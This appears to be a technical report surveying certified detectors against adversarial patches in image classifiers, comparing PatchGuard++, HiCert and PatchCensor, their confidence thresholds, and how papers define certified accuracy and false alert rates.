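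The small gains on ImageNet depend on the baseline, which Saha and colleagues trained themselves. Xiang and colleagues reported results about a point higher for PatchCleanser with the same type of transformer, at 59.0% for a 3% patch, 62.1% for 2% and 66.4% for 1%. Against those results, the search gains 3.3 points for the 3% patch and 1.0 for the 2% patch, but loses 0.8 for the 1% patch. For the ResNet, the retrained baseline is about a point better than the original, so the improvement remains when measured against either one.

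Training on the same masks that certification uses does not weaken the certificate, because the proof holds for any network and the tester still checks every mask on images that the network has not trained on. The improvement also carried over to sets of 16 and 25 masks that Saha and colleagues did not use in training.

### What the search would cost a detector

These are all results for certified recovery, which is harder than certified detection. PatchCleanser's check includes the case where both masks are in the same place, so any picture that passes it also has correct predictions under every single mask. The recovery figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of pictures whose single-mask predictions are all correct. At least 62.3% of ImageNet pictures should pass the strict rule's check against a 3% patch with the better-trained transformer and the same 36 masks.

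The search is also much simpler for a detector, because it uses one mask at a time. Finding the exact worst mask among 36 takes 36 runs, while a single round of the two-size search approximates it in 13.

A training step on one picture takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, since computing the weight changes takes roughly twice as much as classifying the picture. By this rough estimate, the 26-run search with its two training copies makes training take about ten times as much computation, and an exhaustive search over pairs makes it take over 200 times as much. For a detector, with 13 runs and one training copy, the factor would be about five. Saha and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained for only 10 passes through the data, so even a tenfold increase may be practical. The search adds computation only during training, so the finished detector runs no slower.

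### Pretraining on fragments

A masked autoencoder learns to handle missing regions before it learns any labels. The standard recipe, which Kaiming He and co-authors published in 2022, hides 75% of a picture's tokens at random. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the remaining quarter, and a smaller network learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output. After pretraining, the developer discards the smaller network and trains the encoder to predict labels from complete pictures.

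This probably helps certification because the encoder was pretrained on images with missing tokens. A detector's mask for a 2% patch hides 4.6% of the tokens, far fewer than were missing from each pretraining image. To reconstruct the missing tokens, the encoder also has to infer what an object is from scattered fragments, and certification requires a similar skill.

Zhou and colleagues compared a masked autoencoder with an ordinary vision transformer and a ResNet. All certified accuracies below are for the strict rule and a 16-pixel patch.

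| Network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, certified | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 82.5% | 71.7% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 97.5% | 82.2% |
| Vision transformer | 81.7% | 68.9% | 92.3% | 81.7% | 98.8% | 59.1% |
| ResNet | 80.4% | 61.1% | 88.8% | 62.9% | 97.9% | 42.8% |

On GTSRB, the masked autoencoder has the lowest clean accuracy but by far the highest certified accuracy. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 2.8 points higher than the ordinary transformer's, but its clean accuracy is also 0.8 points higher, which accounts for part of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary transformer is better on both measures, although Zhou and colleagues describe the masked autoencoder as the best network for every detector on every dataset. Pretraining on fragments therefore looks like a good default, especially for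 traffic signs, but it's worth testing both networks on the kind of images the detector will be used for.

These detectors mask pixels, so the network receives blank squares instead of fewer tokens. The masked autoencoder's advantage does not seem to require removing tokens exactly as pretraining does.

### Using a pretrained transformer as it is

PatchCensor requires no training on masked images, so Huang and colleagues call it "zero-shot". Its transformer still has to be trained on labelled images in the usual way, and a network that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes needs further training to classify traffic signs.

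The unmodified network keeps its clean accuracy, and changing the bound on patch size requires only a new set of masks. On ImageNet, the unmodified network's certified accuracy against a 2% patch is 67.1%, close to that of the fine-tuned network.

For photographs and small patches, the pretrained network works well enough that fine-tuning may not be worthwhile. The main reason to skip it is the effort, since it didn't lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. For traffic signs, the 29-point gain clearly justifies fine-tuning.

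Zhou and colleagues' December 2025 report still left the detector's dependence on its base network to future work.

### Pictures that training may not rescue

Zhou and colleagues' HiCert tolerates wrong masked predictions if the classifier's confidence in them is low. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, 2.5% of pictures fail even with a confidence threshold of 0.9, mostly ones with objects of two classes or with one object that a mask makes look like another. The strict rule leaves 30.7% uncertified, so most of its failures come from errors that the classifier is less sure of, and training seems more likely to correct those.

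Suppose a picture labeled "dog" shows a dog and a tennis ball. If a mask hides the dog, "tennis ball" is the sensible answer, so training the network to predict "dog" conflicts with what it learns from actual pictures of tennis balls. Greedy Cutout tends to select such masked copies because their loss is high. This may be why it lowered the transformer's clean accuracy by about a percentage point on ImageNet but not at all on CIFAR-10, where pictures usually contain one object. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

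No amount of training can make the strict rule certify both of two images that have different labels but become identical under the same mask. Let x be a sign showing 30 and z an otherwise identical sign showing 80. If a mask M covers the first digit, then x_M = z_M, so the classifier gives both masked images the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of the signs, so the strict rule cannot certify both.

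Whether the conflict can be removed depends on the size of the digit. If the digit is wider than the patch but narrower than the mask, the conflict arises only because the mask is wider than the patch, and a larger set of narrower masks can remove it. If the digit fits inside the patch, the attacker can turn x into z exactly. Any detector that certifies x must then either mislabel the genuine 80 sign as 30 or raise an alert on it, regardless of its training method or mask set.

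Xiang and colleagues mention a related case, a classifier whose task is to recognise masks, where the blank squares could look like the object. They suggest colouring the squares and training the classifier to distinguish them from real masks.

For pictures with two objects, Zhou and colleagues suggest adapting the detector to classifiers that can give a picture several labels. They also propose giving each masked copy some reliable information about what the mask hides. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the proof, because the attacker controls the pixels under the mask that covers the patch. Any information derived from those pixels could differ between the clean and attacked pictures, so their masked copies could no longer be identical.

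## Tolerating some disagreement with confidence thresholds

Even a well-trained classifier mislabels some masked copies, and under the strict agreement rule one such error raises an alert on an untampered picture. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the rule raises a false alert on about one in six of the pictures that Zhou and colleagues' masked autoencoder labels correctly.

Many of the wrong masked predictions have low confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it outputs. Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 random ImageNet images and, for each image with at least one wrong masked prediction, recorded the highest confidence among the wrong ones. These values were spread across the range from 0 to 1, with no sharp peak. When every masked prediction for an image was correct, the lowest confidence among them was usually still fairly high.

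Three detectors use this difference, each with its own confidence threshold τ. Raising τ reduces both alerts and certificates in McCoyd and colleagues' detector and in PatchGuard++, but increases both in HiCert. All three proofs require the classifier to return the same confidence whenever it receives the same input, but they don't require that confidence to be a good estimate of the chance of being right. Poor estimates only reduce how many pictures get a certificate or pass without an alert.

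### Blocks of nine that vote or abstain

The simplest version of McCoyd and colleagues' detector counts a 3 by 3 block of masked predictions only if all nine agree, but a cluster of errors can still fill a block. For one clean handwritten 3, the classifier predicts 5 under a group of neighbouring masks, which triggers a false alert. The detector can't distinguish this image from a 5 with a patch that makes the classifier predict 3 on most masked copies.

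The full version replaces unanimity with an average. For each mask position the classifier returns a score for every label, and the detector then works as follows:

1. For each 3 by 3 block and each label c, take the nine scores for c, drop the lowest and average the other eight.
2. If the average is at least τ, the block votes for c. If no label reaches τ, the block abstains.
3. If the votes name two or more labels, raise an alert. If they name only one, output it.

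A clean picture earns a certificate if every block votes for the true label y, with no abstentions.

Suppose τ is 0.9 and the scores for the true label in one block are 0.97 eight times and 0.10 once. The plain average is 0.87, so the block would abstain. Dropping the lowest score raises the average to 0.97, so the block votes. If two of the nine scores are low, say 0.10 and 0.20, dropping the lower one leaves an average of 0.87 and the block abstains. No block can vote for two labels if τ is above 9/16, because two votes would need a total probability of at least 16τ, and the nine copies' probabilities sum to 9.

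The proof resembles the one for the strict rule. Wherever the patch lies, there is a block of nine masks that each hide all of it, provided the masks overhang the picture's edges. The nine masked copies are then the same for the clean and the attacked picture, so the block votes the same way on both. On a certified picture that vote is for y. If any other block votes for a different label, the detector raises an alert. If the attacker makes all the other blocks abstain, the only vote left is for y and the output is correct.

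At τ = 0.9 the clean 3 passes without an alert because the blocks of low-confidence 5s now abstain. It doesn't earn a certificate, and McCoyd and colleagues warn that the detector would miss a sticker under a non-voting area. An attacker could put the patch where the untouched block abstains and win all the remaining votes. McCoyd and colleagues also leave unclear what the detector should do if every block abstains. Raising an alert seems safest, and it would not affect certified pictures, which always keep at least one vote.

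McCoyd and colleagues report three settings per dataset for a 5 by 5 patch, but not the τ used for each. Each cell below shows the correct-and-silent rate, then the certified accuracy, both averaged over four training runs.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Most certificates | Middle setting | Fewest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 78.8%, 77.6% | 90.6%, 62.1% | 92.4%, 43.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8% | 85.4%, 84.3% | 93.0%, 69.4% | 93.9%, 42.0% |
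| MNIST | 99.6% | 95.1%, 94.9% | 99.0%, 75.8% | 99.4%, 64.2% |

On CIFAR-10, moving from the first setting to the middle one raises the correct-and-silent rate by 11.8 points and lowers certified accuracy by 15.5 points. Moving from the middle setting to the last raises the correct-and-silent rate by only 1.8 points and lowers certified accuracy by another 18.3. At the last setting, the detector hardly ever raises a false alert, but more than half of the pictures it labels correctly and silently have no guarantee. The last setting is a poor choice unless false alerts are extremely harmful.

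The averaged version of this detector can certify some pictures that have a wrong masked prediction. Zhou and colleagues write that the detector, like PatchGuard++, cannot certify any such picture, but that is true only of the unanimous version. Suppose every masked copy gives the true label a score of 0.98, except for one that gives it 0.05. Every block that contains the odd copy discards its score and still averages 0.98, so all blocks vote for the true label and the picture is certified. The same holds for several such errors if no block contains two of them. The averaged version needs extra masks to provide ninefold coverage.

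### Ignoring hesitant disagreement

PatchGuard++ applies its threshold to each masked prediction separately, so one covering mask per patch position is enough. Xiang and Mittal describe a masked prediction with low confidence as abstaining. At run time, the detector raises an alert if some mask M gives

f(x̂_M) ≠ f(x̂) with confidence above τ

and otherwise outputs f(x̂). A clean picture x with true label y earns a certificate if every mask M gives

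f(x_M) = y with confidence above τ.

To prove this, suppose an attacked version x′ has f(x′) ≠ y, and let M be a mask that covers the patch. The masked copies x′_M and x_M are identical, so f(x′_M) = y with confidence above τ. This confident prediction disagrees with f(x′), so the detector raises an alert.

Without the confidence condition in the certificate, the model might classify the copy that hides the patch correctly but with low confidence. The detector would then ignore the one copy the attacker cannot influence. Xiang and Mittal's pseudocode has a small error. Its certification test accepts a confidence of exactly τ, but its run-time test ignores it, so the guarantee fails in that case. Zhou and colleagues' restatement requires a confidence above τ in both tests, as this report does.

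The six-pixel strips used earlier show the effect of the threshold. Let the toy classifier, which outputs "red" for a positive total t and "blue" otherwise, have a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−|t|/4))

which gives 0.68 for a total of 3 and 0.82 for a total of 6, whatever the sign.

The uneven strip (−1, −1, 5, 3, 3, −1), whose true label is red, raises a false alert under the strict rule because the copy with pixels 2–4 masked sums to −3 and is classified as blue. With τ = 0.7, PatchGuard++ ignores the blue prediction because its confidence is only 0.68, and it correctly outputs "red" without an alert. The strip still has no certificate, and an attacker who writes −9 into pixels 2 and 3 turns every prediction blue without setting off an alert.

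The even strip (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) gives three red masked predictions with confidence 0.82, so it is certified at τ = 0.7. At τ = 0.85, the clean strip still raises no alert, but it is no longer certified. If the attacker writes −9 into pixels 2 and 3, the prediction for the full strip turns blue, and only the masked copy that hides the patch is still predicted red. That prediction's confidence of 0.82 is below the threshold, so the detector ignores it and outputs the wrong label without an alert, whereas the strict rule would have raised one.

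Xiang and Mittal ran their detector with several thresholds on BagNet-33, the network with small receptive fields. The patch covers at most 2% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette, and at most 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists the correct-and-silent rate, then the certified accuracy.

| τ | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9%, 28.0% | 96.9%, 87.7% | 84.8%, 68.9% |
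| 0.7 | 62.7%, 32.0% | 96.6%, 90.2% | 82.5%, 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 62.1%, 35.5% | 96.1%, 91.8% | 80.2%, 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.9%, 39.0% | 95.3%, 92.9% | 78.0%, 76.3% |
| 0.3 | 56.1%, 45.4% | not reported | not reported |

Lowering τ steadily raises certified accuracy and reduces the share of pictures labeled correctly without an alert, but the trade-off varies a lot. On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 11 points and reduces correct predictions without an alert by 2 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change gains 7.4 points and loses 6.8. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 on ImageNet gains 6.4 points and loses 4.8. A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes little sense on ImageNet, where BagNet labels only about 63% of pictures correctly and the detector has almost no false alerts left to remove.

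### Alerting on hesitant agreement

HiCert, the detector in Zhou and colleagues' December 2025 report, keeps every alert that the strict rule raises and adds more. (*HiCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version.) At run time, it classifies x̂ and all its masked copies and raises an alert if either of these holds:

- some masked copy gets a different label from f(x̂);
- some masked copy gets the label f(x̂) with a confidence below τ.

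It is silent only if all the labels match and every masked prediction has a confidence of at least τ.

The certification test is more lenient than the one for the strict rule. A clean image x is certified if every wrong prediction on a masked copy has confidence below τ, whatever the confidence of the correct predictions.

The certificate can tolerate wrong predictions on masked copies of the clean image if their confidence is below the threshold, because the detector raises an alert at run time whenever a masked copy gets a low-confidence prediction. To get a wrong label past the detector, the attacker needs the classifier to predict that label with high confidence on every masked copy. The attacker cannot change the copy whose mask covers the patch, so if its prediction had low confidence on the clean image, it still does under attack.

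The theorem states that if x passes the certification test, every x′ in A(x) with f(x′) ≠ y raises an alert. Take any such x′ and a mask M that covers its patch. Then x′_M = x_M, so the label and the confidence of this copy are the same before and after the attack. The proof has two cases:

1. If f(x_M) = y, then f(x′_M) = y as well. Since f(x′) ≠ y, the labels disagree and the detector raises an alert.
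2. If f(x_M) is some wrong label z, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ.
   - If f(x′) is not z, the labels disagree and the detector raises an alert.
   - If f(x′) is z, the labels agree, but the confidence of this copy is below τ, and the detector raises an alert.

The uneven strip shows the case where f(x′) = z. Its only wrong masked prediction is the blue one with confidence 0.68, so HiCert certifies it at τ = 0.7. The attacker again writes −9 into pixels 2 and 3, and every prediction again turns blue. The copy with pixels 2–4 masked still adds up to −3 and has a confidence of 0.68, so the detector raises an alert on an attack that beats both the strict rule and PatchGuard++. It also raises an alert on the clean strip, as the strict rule does.

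The proof does not use f(x), so it also covers pictures that the classifier mislabels before any attack. If such a picture has a certificate, it triggers an alert even when clean, because A(x) includes the clean picture. If the misread cliff sign has a certificate, any patch within the bound that keeps the wrong label also triggers an alert.

The model labels the dim strip (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1) blue, though its true label is red, and the strict rule raises no alert. The pixels in each masked copy sum to −3, which gives a confidence of 0.68. This is below τ = 0.7, so HiCert certifies the strip and raises an alert on it. An attacker can make the strip as blue as the pixel limits allow, but the copy that hides the patch still has a confidence of 0.68, so HiCert still raises an alert.

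How many mislabelled images are certified depends on how confident the classifier is in its mistakes. On ImageNet at τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies about two thirds of the mislabelled images, while the strict rule certifies almost none.

Some errors on masked pictures are too confident for any reasonable threshold to tolerate. When a mask hides the dial of a combination lock in one ImageNet picture, the classifier outputs "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95, which fairly describes what is still visible. Another picture is labeled "flagpole" but also contains a church, and when a mask hides the flag, the classifier outputs "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Certifying either picture would require a τ above 0.95, and the detector would then raise an alert on nearly every clean picture.

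### The same threshold in opposite directions

PatchGuard++ and HiCert use the same information, a label and a confidence for each masked copy, and they differ in how they treat hesitant predictions. Take a clean picture that the classifier labels correctly, and call a masked prediction confident if its confidence is above τ. Leaving aside exact ties, the two detectors respond as follows:

| Masked predictions on the clean picture | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
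|---|---|---|
| All correct and confident | silent, certified | silent, certified |
| At least one hesitant, none both wrong and confident | silent, not certified | alert, certified |
| At least one both wrong and confident | alert, not certified | alert, not certified |

Only the middle row differs. For those pictures, PatchGuard++ gives up the guarantee to avoid an alert, and HiCert accepts the alert to get the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two detectors treat exactly the same set of pictures differently here. It follows that PatchGuard++'s correct-and-silent rate always equals HiCert's certified accuracy at the same τ, and the other way round. Their ImageNet results for the masked autoencoder and a 2% patch match this apart from rounding:

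| τ | PatchGuard++ correct-and-silent rate, HiCert certified accuracy | PatchGuard++ certified accuracy, HiCert correct-and-silent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict rule) | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% |

Raising τ moves more pictures into the middle row, so the first column rises above the strict rule's 69.3% and the second falls below it. Most of the first column's gain comes early. Going from the strict rule to τ = 0.5 raises the first column by 8.6 points and lowers the second by 7.9, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the first by 0.4 and lowers the second by 28.7. A PatchGuard++ user who wants fewer false alerts and a HiCert user who wants more certificates both have good reason to keep τ well below 0.9.

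In general, a detector of this type has a fixed rule for which labels each masked prediction supports. It raises an alert unless every masked prediction supports f(x̂), and it certifies a clean picture if no masked prediction supports a wrong label. The attack doesn't change the masked copy that hides the patch, so the prediction on that copy still supports no wrong label, and any wrong output raises an alert. A low-confidence prediction supports its own label under the strict rule, every label under PatchGuard++, and no label under HiCert.

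This also explains why neither threshold can raise the share of pictures that are both certified and silent. For such a picture, the strict rule requires only that every masked prediction be correct, while PatchGuard++ and HiCert also require every one to be confident. The strict rule's 69.3% is therefore the most either detector can reach with this classifier and these masks, and a higher share requires changing the classifier or the mask set.

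The proof would also work if confident predictions, rather than unconfident ones, supported no label. Zhou and colleagues reversed the inequality in HiCert, so that a picture was certified if all its wrong masked predictions were more confident than τ. The reversed rule needed a small τ to certify most pictures with wrong masked predictions, but a small τ would make it raise an alert on nearly every clean picture, since correct masked predictions are usually confident. A reversed version of PatchGuard++ still could not certify any picture with a wrong masked prediction.

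### The limits τ = 0 and τ = 1

At τ = 0, HiCert becomes the strict rule. No confidence is below 0, so an image passes the certification test only if none of its masked predictions are wrong, and HiCert raises an alert only when the labels differ. PatchGuard++ also becomes the strict rule at τ = 0, because every confidence is above 0.

At τ = 1, neither HiCert nor PatchGuard++ is useful. A classifier's confidence is always below 1, at least before rounding, so HiCert certifies every picture and raises an alert on every input. Its guarantee holds but is useless, because clean pictures trigger alerts too. PatchGuard++ ignores every prediction because none is confident enough, so it never raises an alert and certifies nothing, which leaves the classifier undefended.

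Zhou and colleagues varied τ for HiCert in steps of 0.01 and found that the share of certified pictures and the false alert ratio hardly changed until τ reached about 0.4. Small thresholds have little effect because a classifier's confidence in its top label is seldom that low. In a two-label problem like the toy strips, the top label always has a probability of at least one half, so a τ below 0.5 has no effect.

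Trying out thresholds takes almost no extra computation. The classifier computes a confidence whenever it predicts a label, so a tester can store both for every masked copy and recompute the results for any τ without running the network again. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, recomputing the results took less than a second for all the test pictures in one configuration.

A certificate's validity depends on the τ used at run time. If HiCert certifies a picture at τ = 0.6, the wrong masked predictions have confidences below 0.6, and therefore below 0.7, so the certificate remains valid for a detector running at 0.7 but may fail at 0.5. With PatchGuard++, a certificate issued at 0.6 remains valid at 0.5 but may fail at 0.7. With either method, a defender can make the detector more sensitive after certification without redoing the tests, but must certify the pictures again to make it less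 sensitive.

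## Measuring clean accuracy, certified accuracy and false alerts

Changing the confidence threshold can raise certified accuracy while making the detector alert on most clean images, so one number isn't enough to describe a detector. Papers in this field report about seven measures, and sometimes define the same measure differently.

### Seven measures

All seven measures come from running the detector on a test set of N unmodified pictures. For each picture x with true label y, the tester records whether f(x) = y, whether the detector raises an alert, and whether x is certified. In the formulas below, #(…) is the number of test pictures that meet every condition in the brackets.

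| Measure | Formula | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | #(f(x) = y) / N | |
| Correct-and-silent rate | #(f(x) = y, no alert) / N | "clean accuracy" in some papers |
| Certified accuracy | #(f(x) = y, certified) / N | provable robust accuracy |
| Certified ratio | #(certified) / N | |
| False alert ratio | #(f(x) = y, alert) / #(f(x) = y) | |
| False silent ratio | #(f(x) ≠ y, no alert) / #(f(x) ≠ y) | |
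| Silent accuracy | #(f(x) = y, no alert) / #(no alert) | accuracy in the trust (or robust) domain |

The first four measures are shares of all pictures, but the last three are shares of smaller sets. A false alert ratio of 16% means that the detector raises an alert on 16% of the pictures the classifier labels correctly, and those false alerts may make up only 13% of all pictures.

Clean accuracy depends only on the classifier. The certified ratio counts mislabelled pictures as well as correctly labelled ones, so it depends on which definition of certified detection the tester uses.

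### Two meanings of "clean accuracy"

PatchGuard++ returns either a label or an alert. Xiang and Mittal count an alert on a clean image as an error, as do McCoyd and colleagues, so their clean accuracy is the percentage of clean images that are labeled correctly without an alert. On ImageNet, PatchGuard++'s clean accuracy falls from 62.9% to 60.9% as τ goes from 0.8 to 0.5. The network stays the same, so the whole drop comes from extra alerts.

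Huang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues instead count every correct label, whether or not the detector raises an alert. In a PatchCensor footnote, Huang and colleagues warn that their definition differs from that of earlier detectors and explain that they want to show how pretraining affects the base model.

Either convention is reasonable. The correct-and-silent rate measures how often the whole system gives a correct prediction without raising an alert, while clean accuracy measures only the classifier inside it. A table that puts both in one column compares different quantities.

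*Zero-Shot Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches with Vision Transformers* (Huang and Li, 2021), the first version of PatchCensor, then called PatchVeto, copied the older detectors' figures from the original papers and set them beside its own. In its column of ImageNet clean accuracies, PatchVeto's 81.8% is the transformer's accuracy with alerts ignored, while ScaleCert's 58.5% is the share of clean images classified correctly without an alert, so the 23-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison.

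If alerts are ignored for both methods, ScaleCert's ResNet-50 reaches about 74%, and PatchVeto leads by about 8 points. If alerts count as errors for both, PatchVeto drops to 67.2% and leads by 8.7 points. The CIFAR-10 column has the same fault. It compares PatchVeto's 98.7% with 78.8% for one setting of McCoyd and colleagues' detector, although that detector's network labels 92.5% of clean pictures correctly.

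Zhou and colleagues point out that the two main tables in the published PatchCensor article also use one name for different measures, and that an updated version corrects this. The corrected table gives a clean accuracy of 62.96% for PatchGuard++ at every threshold and 92.5% for McCoyd and colleagues' detector at every setting. These figures should stay constant because changing a threshold does not change the network. Zhou and colleagues use the corrected figures in their comparison and leave ScaleCert's clean accuracy blank. For traffic signs, where PatchCensor's own tables disagree, they use the lower certified accuracy.

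If both kinds of "clean accuracy" are available for a network, the false alert ratio is 1 − (correct-and-silent rate / clean accuracy). For PatchGuard++ on ImageNet at τ = 0.5, this is 1 − (60.9 / 62.96), so the detector raises a false alert on 3.3% of correctly labelled pictures. At τ = 0.3, the correct-and-silent rate is 56.1% and the false alert ratio is 10.9%.

Papers also differ on whether certified accuracy counts pictures that set off an alert when clean. Zhou and colleagues report that two older papers, by McCoyd and colleagues and by Xiang and Mittal, leave these pictures out, while the papers on ViP, PatchCensor, CrossCert and HiCert include them. The choice makes no difference for the two older detectors, because they never raise an alert on a correctly labelled clean picture that they certify. It matters for HiCert, which can certify a clean picture and still raise an alert on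 it. At τ = 0.8 on ImageNet, HiCert's certified accuracy is 82.0% with these pictures and 42.4% without them.

### Certified accuracy under the strict rule

For any detector, the definitions give

correct-and-silent rate = clean accuracy × (1 − false alert ratio)

because the false alert ratio is the share of correctly labelled pictures that set off an alert, and the rest are silent. Under the strict agreement rule, the left side is also the certified accuracy, because the detector is silent on a correctly labelled picture exactly when f(x_M) = y for every mask M, which is also the condition for certifying it. Therefore

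certified accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − false alert ratio)

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with a masked autoencoder, 36 pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch. Clean accuracy was 82.5% and the false alert ratio was 16.0%. They report a certified accuracy of 69.3%, which equals 82.5% × 0.840.

The correct-and-silent rate also equals the share of pictures on which the detector is silent times the accuracy on those pictures. Huang and colleagues list both factors for PatchCensor's fine-tuned transformer with a 2% patch. The detector was silent on 75.92% of pictures, and the predicted label was correct for 91.43% of those, which gives the 69.41% they report as certified accuracy. That network's clean accuracy is 82.73%, so its false alert ratio must be 1 − 69.41/82.73 = 16.1%.

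A reader can work out the false alert ratio of any strict-rule detector from its clean accuracy and certified accuracy, even if the paper doesn't report it. For PatchCensor's pretrained transformer, the ratio rises from 12.0% against a 0.5% patch to 54.6% against a 25% patch.

The gap between clean and certified accuracy, in percentage points, is the share of all pictures that are correctly labelled but set off an alert. With a fixed classifier, any change to the masks that certifies n more correctly labelled pictures therefore removes n false alerts.

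The two confidence thresholds make this identity fail in opposite directions. PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8 has a false alert ratio of only 0.7% with the same masked autoencoder, so the identity gives a certified accuracy of about 82%, but the actual value is 42.4%. For HiCert at τ = 0.8, the identity gives 42.4%, but the certified accuracy is 82.0%. Applying the identity to HiCert's clean and certified accuracies would give a false alert ratio of 0.6%, far below the measured 48.6%.

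### HiCert's alerts on clean pictures

The tester records three yes-or-no results for each picture, which sort the pictures into eight groups. Zhou and colleagues give the size of each group for several detectors in the ImageNet test described above. The table shows percentages of all pictures, so each column adds up to 100 apart from rounding.

| Clean label | Alert on the clean picture | Certified | Strict rule | PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 |
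|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | no | yes | 69.3 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 13.7 |
| right | no | no | 0 | 39.6 | 0 | 0 |
| right | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 39.6 | 68.7 |
| right | yes | no | 13.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| wrong | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | no | no | 6.6 | 17.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| wrong | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| wrong | yes | no | 10.9 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The fifth row is empty for every detector. It would be empty on any dataset, because a guarantee that covers every wrong label requires an alert on any certified picture that is mislabelled when clean. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute this to the rarity of mislabelled ImageNet pictures whose masked copies strongly support the true label.

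HiCert's certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 is the sum of the first and third rows, 42.4 + 39.6 = 82.0%. Almost half of that comes from pictures on which the detector raises an alert even without an attack. The false alert ratio is (39.6 + 0.5) / 82.5, or 48.6%. At τ = 0.9, certified accuracy rises to 82.4% and the false alert ratio to 68.8 / 82.5, or 83.4%.

These ratios leave out alerts on mislabelled pictures, which Zhou and colleagues count as useful because they keep wrong labels out of the next step. But someone still has to respond to those alerts, even though the pictures have no patch. The total alert rate on clean pictures therefore needs the last two rows as well. It is 13.2 + 10.9 = 24.1% for the strict rule, 39.6 + 0.5 + 11.9 + 4.6 = 56.6% for HiCert at τ = 0.8, and 86.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.9.

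The next table gives the measures for each threshold. The total alert rate follows from the group sizes, and the last row follows from the definitions.

| Detector | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio | False alert ratio | False silent ratio | Silent accuracy | Total alert rate on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 91.3% | 24.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 81.6% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 94.3% | 34.9% |
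| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 86.0% | 30.9% | 15.5% | 95.5% | 40.2% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 90.1% | 37.6% | 10.3% | 96.6% | 46.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 93.8% | 48.6% | 6.1% | 97.5% | 56.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 97.5% | 83.4% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 86.1% |
| Alert on everything | 82.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined | 100% |

As τ rises, each additional certified picture comes with more alerts. Going from the strict rule to τ = 0.5 adds 10.8 points of alerts and certifies another 12.3% of pictures. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 9.9 points of alerts and certifies another 3.7%. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 certifies the same additional 3.7% but adds 29.5 points of alerts, which seems hard to justify in any application that uses the classifier's labels.

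In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues say that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy from ViP's 9.1 points to 0.1. The arithmetic is right, but the two gaps mean different things. ViP follows the strict rule, so its gap is essentially the share of all pictures that raise false alerts. HiCert's gap is 0.1 points at τ = 0.9, where 68.8% of all pictures raise false alerts.

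HiCert's false alert ratio is also high on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Zhou and colleagues report PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy for all three of their datasets. This equals HiCert's correct-and-silent rate at the same τ, so HiCert's false alert ratio can be calculated using the first formula of this section's identity. On CIFAR-100 at τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy is 88.4% and its false alert ratio is 42.4%, compared with 75.0% and 16.9% for the strict rule. On GTSRB at τ = 0.9, HiCert's certified accuracy is 96.6%, close to the clean accuracy of 97.5%, but it raises a false alert on 59.1% of the correctly labelled traffic signs.

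Certified accuracy also doesn't always show the effect of a stronger attacker. When Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert against other patch shapes, its certified accuracy hardly changed, but its false alert ratio rose from 47.1% for one square to 55.6% for a rectangle of any shape and 61.2% for two squares. In each test, the patches covered 1% of the picture in total.

### The detector that always alerts

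A detector that raises an alert on every input never outputs a wrong label without an alert, so every picture meets the definition of a certified picture. Its certified ratio is 100% without any masks, even if its classifier guesses at random. Its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy, which is the highest value possible.

This is an extreme case of a general pattern. Suppose detectors A and B use the same classifier, and B raises an alert whenever A does and sometimes when A doesn't. Any picture that is safe with A is also safe with B, because extra alerts never let a wrong label through. A measure that counts only certificates therefore never falls when a detector adds alerts.

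Zhou and colleagues also report a defence success ratio, the share of test pictures for which an attack program fails to produce a wrong label without an alert. A detector that always alerts scores 100%, so attacking it would not expose the trick either.

HiCert becomes this detector at τ = 1. Zhou and colleagues list the false alert ratio, the false silent ratio and silent accuracy as secondary measures, partly because alerts on clean pictures cannot represent how a detector behaves on all possible inputs. But certified accuracy is also a count over the same clean pictures. The alert rate is easier to interpret, since it estimates how often an operator will see alerts in ordinary use.

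A detector that never raises an alert has a false alert ratio of zero and a correct-and-silent rate equal to its clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is zero if the patch can change every label. An evaluation therefore needs at least one measure of performance on clean images and one of protection against patches, such as the correct-and-silent rate and certified accuracy.

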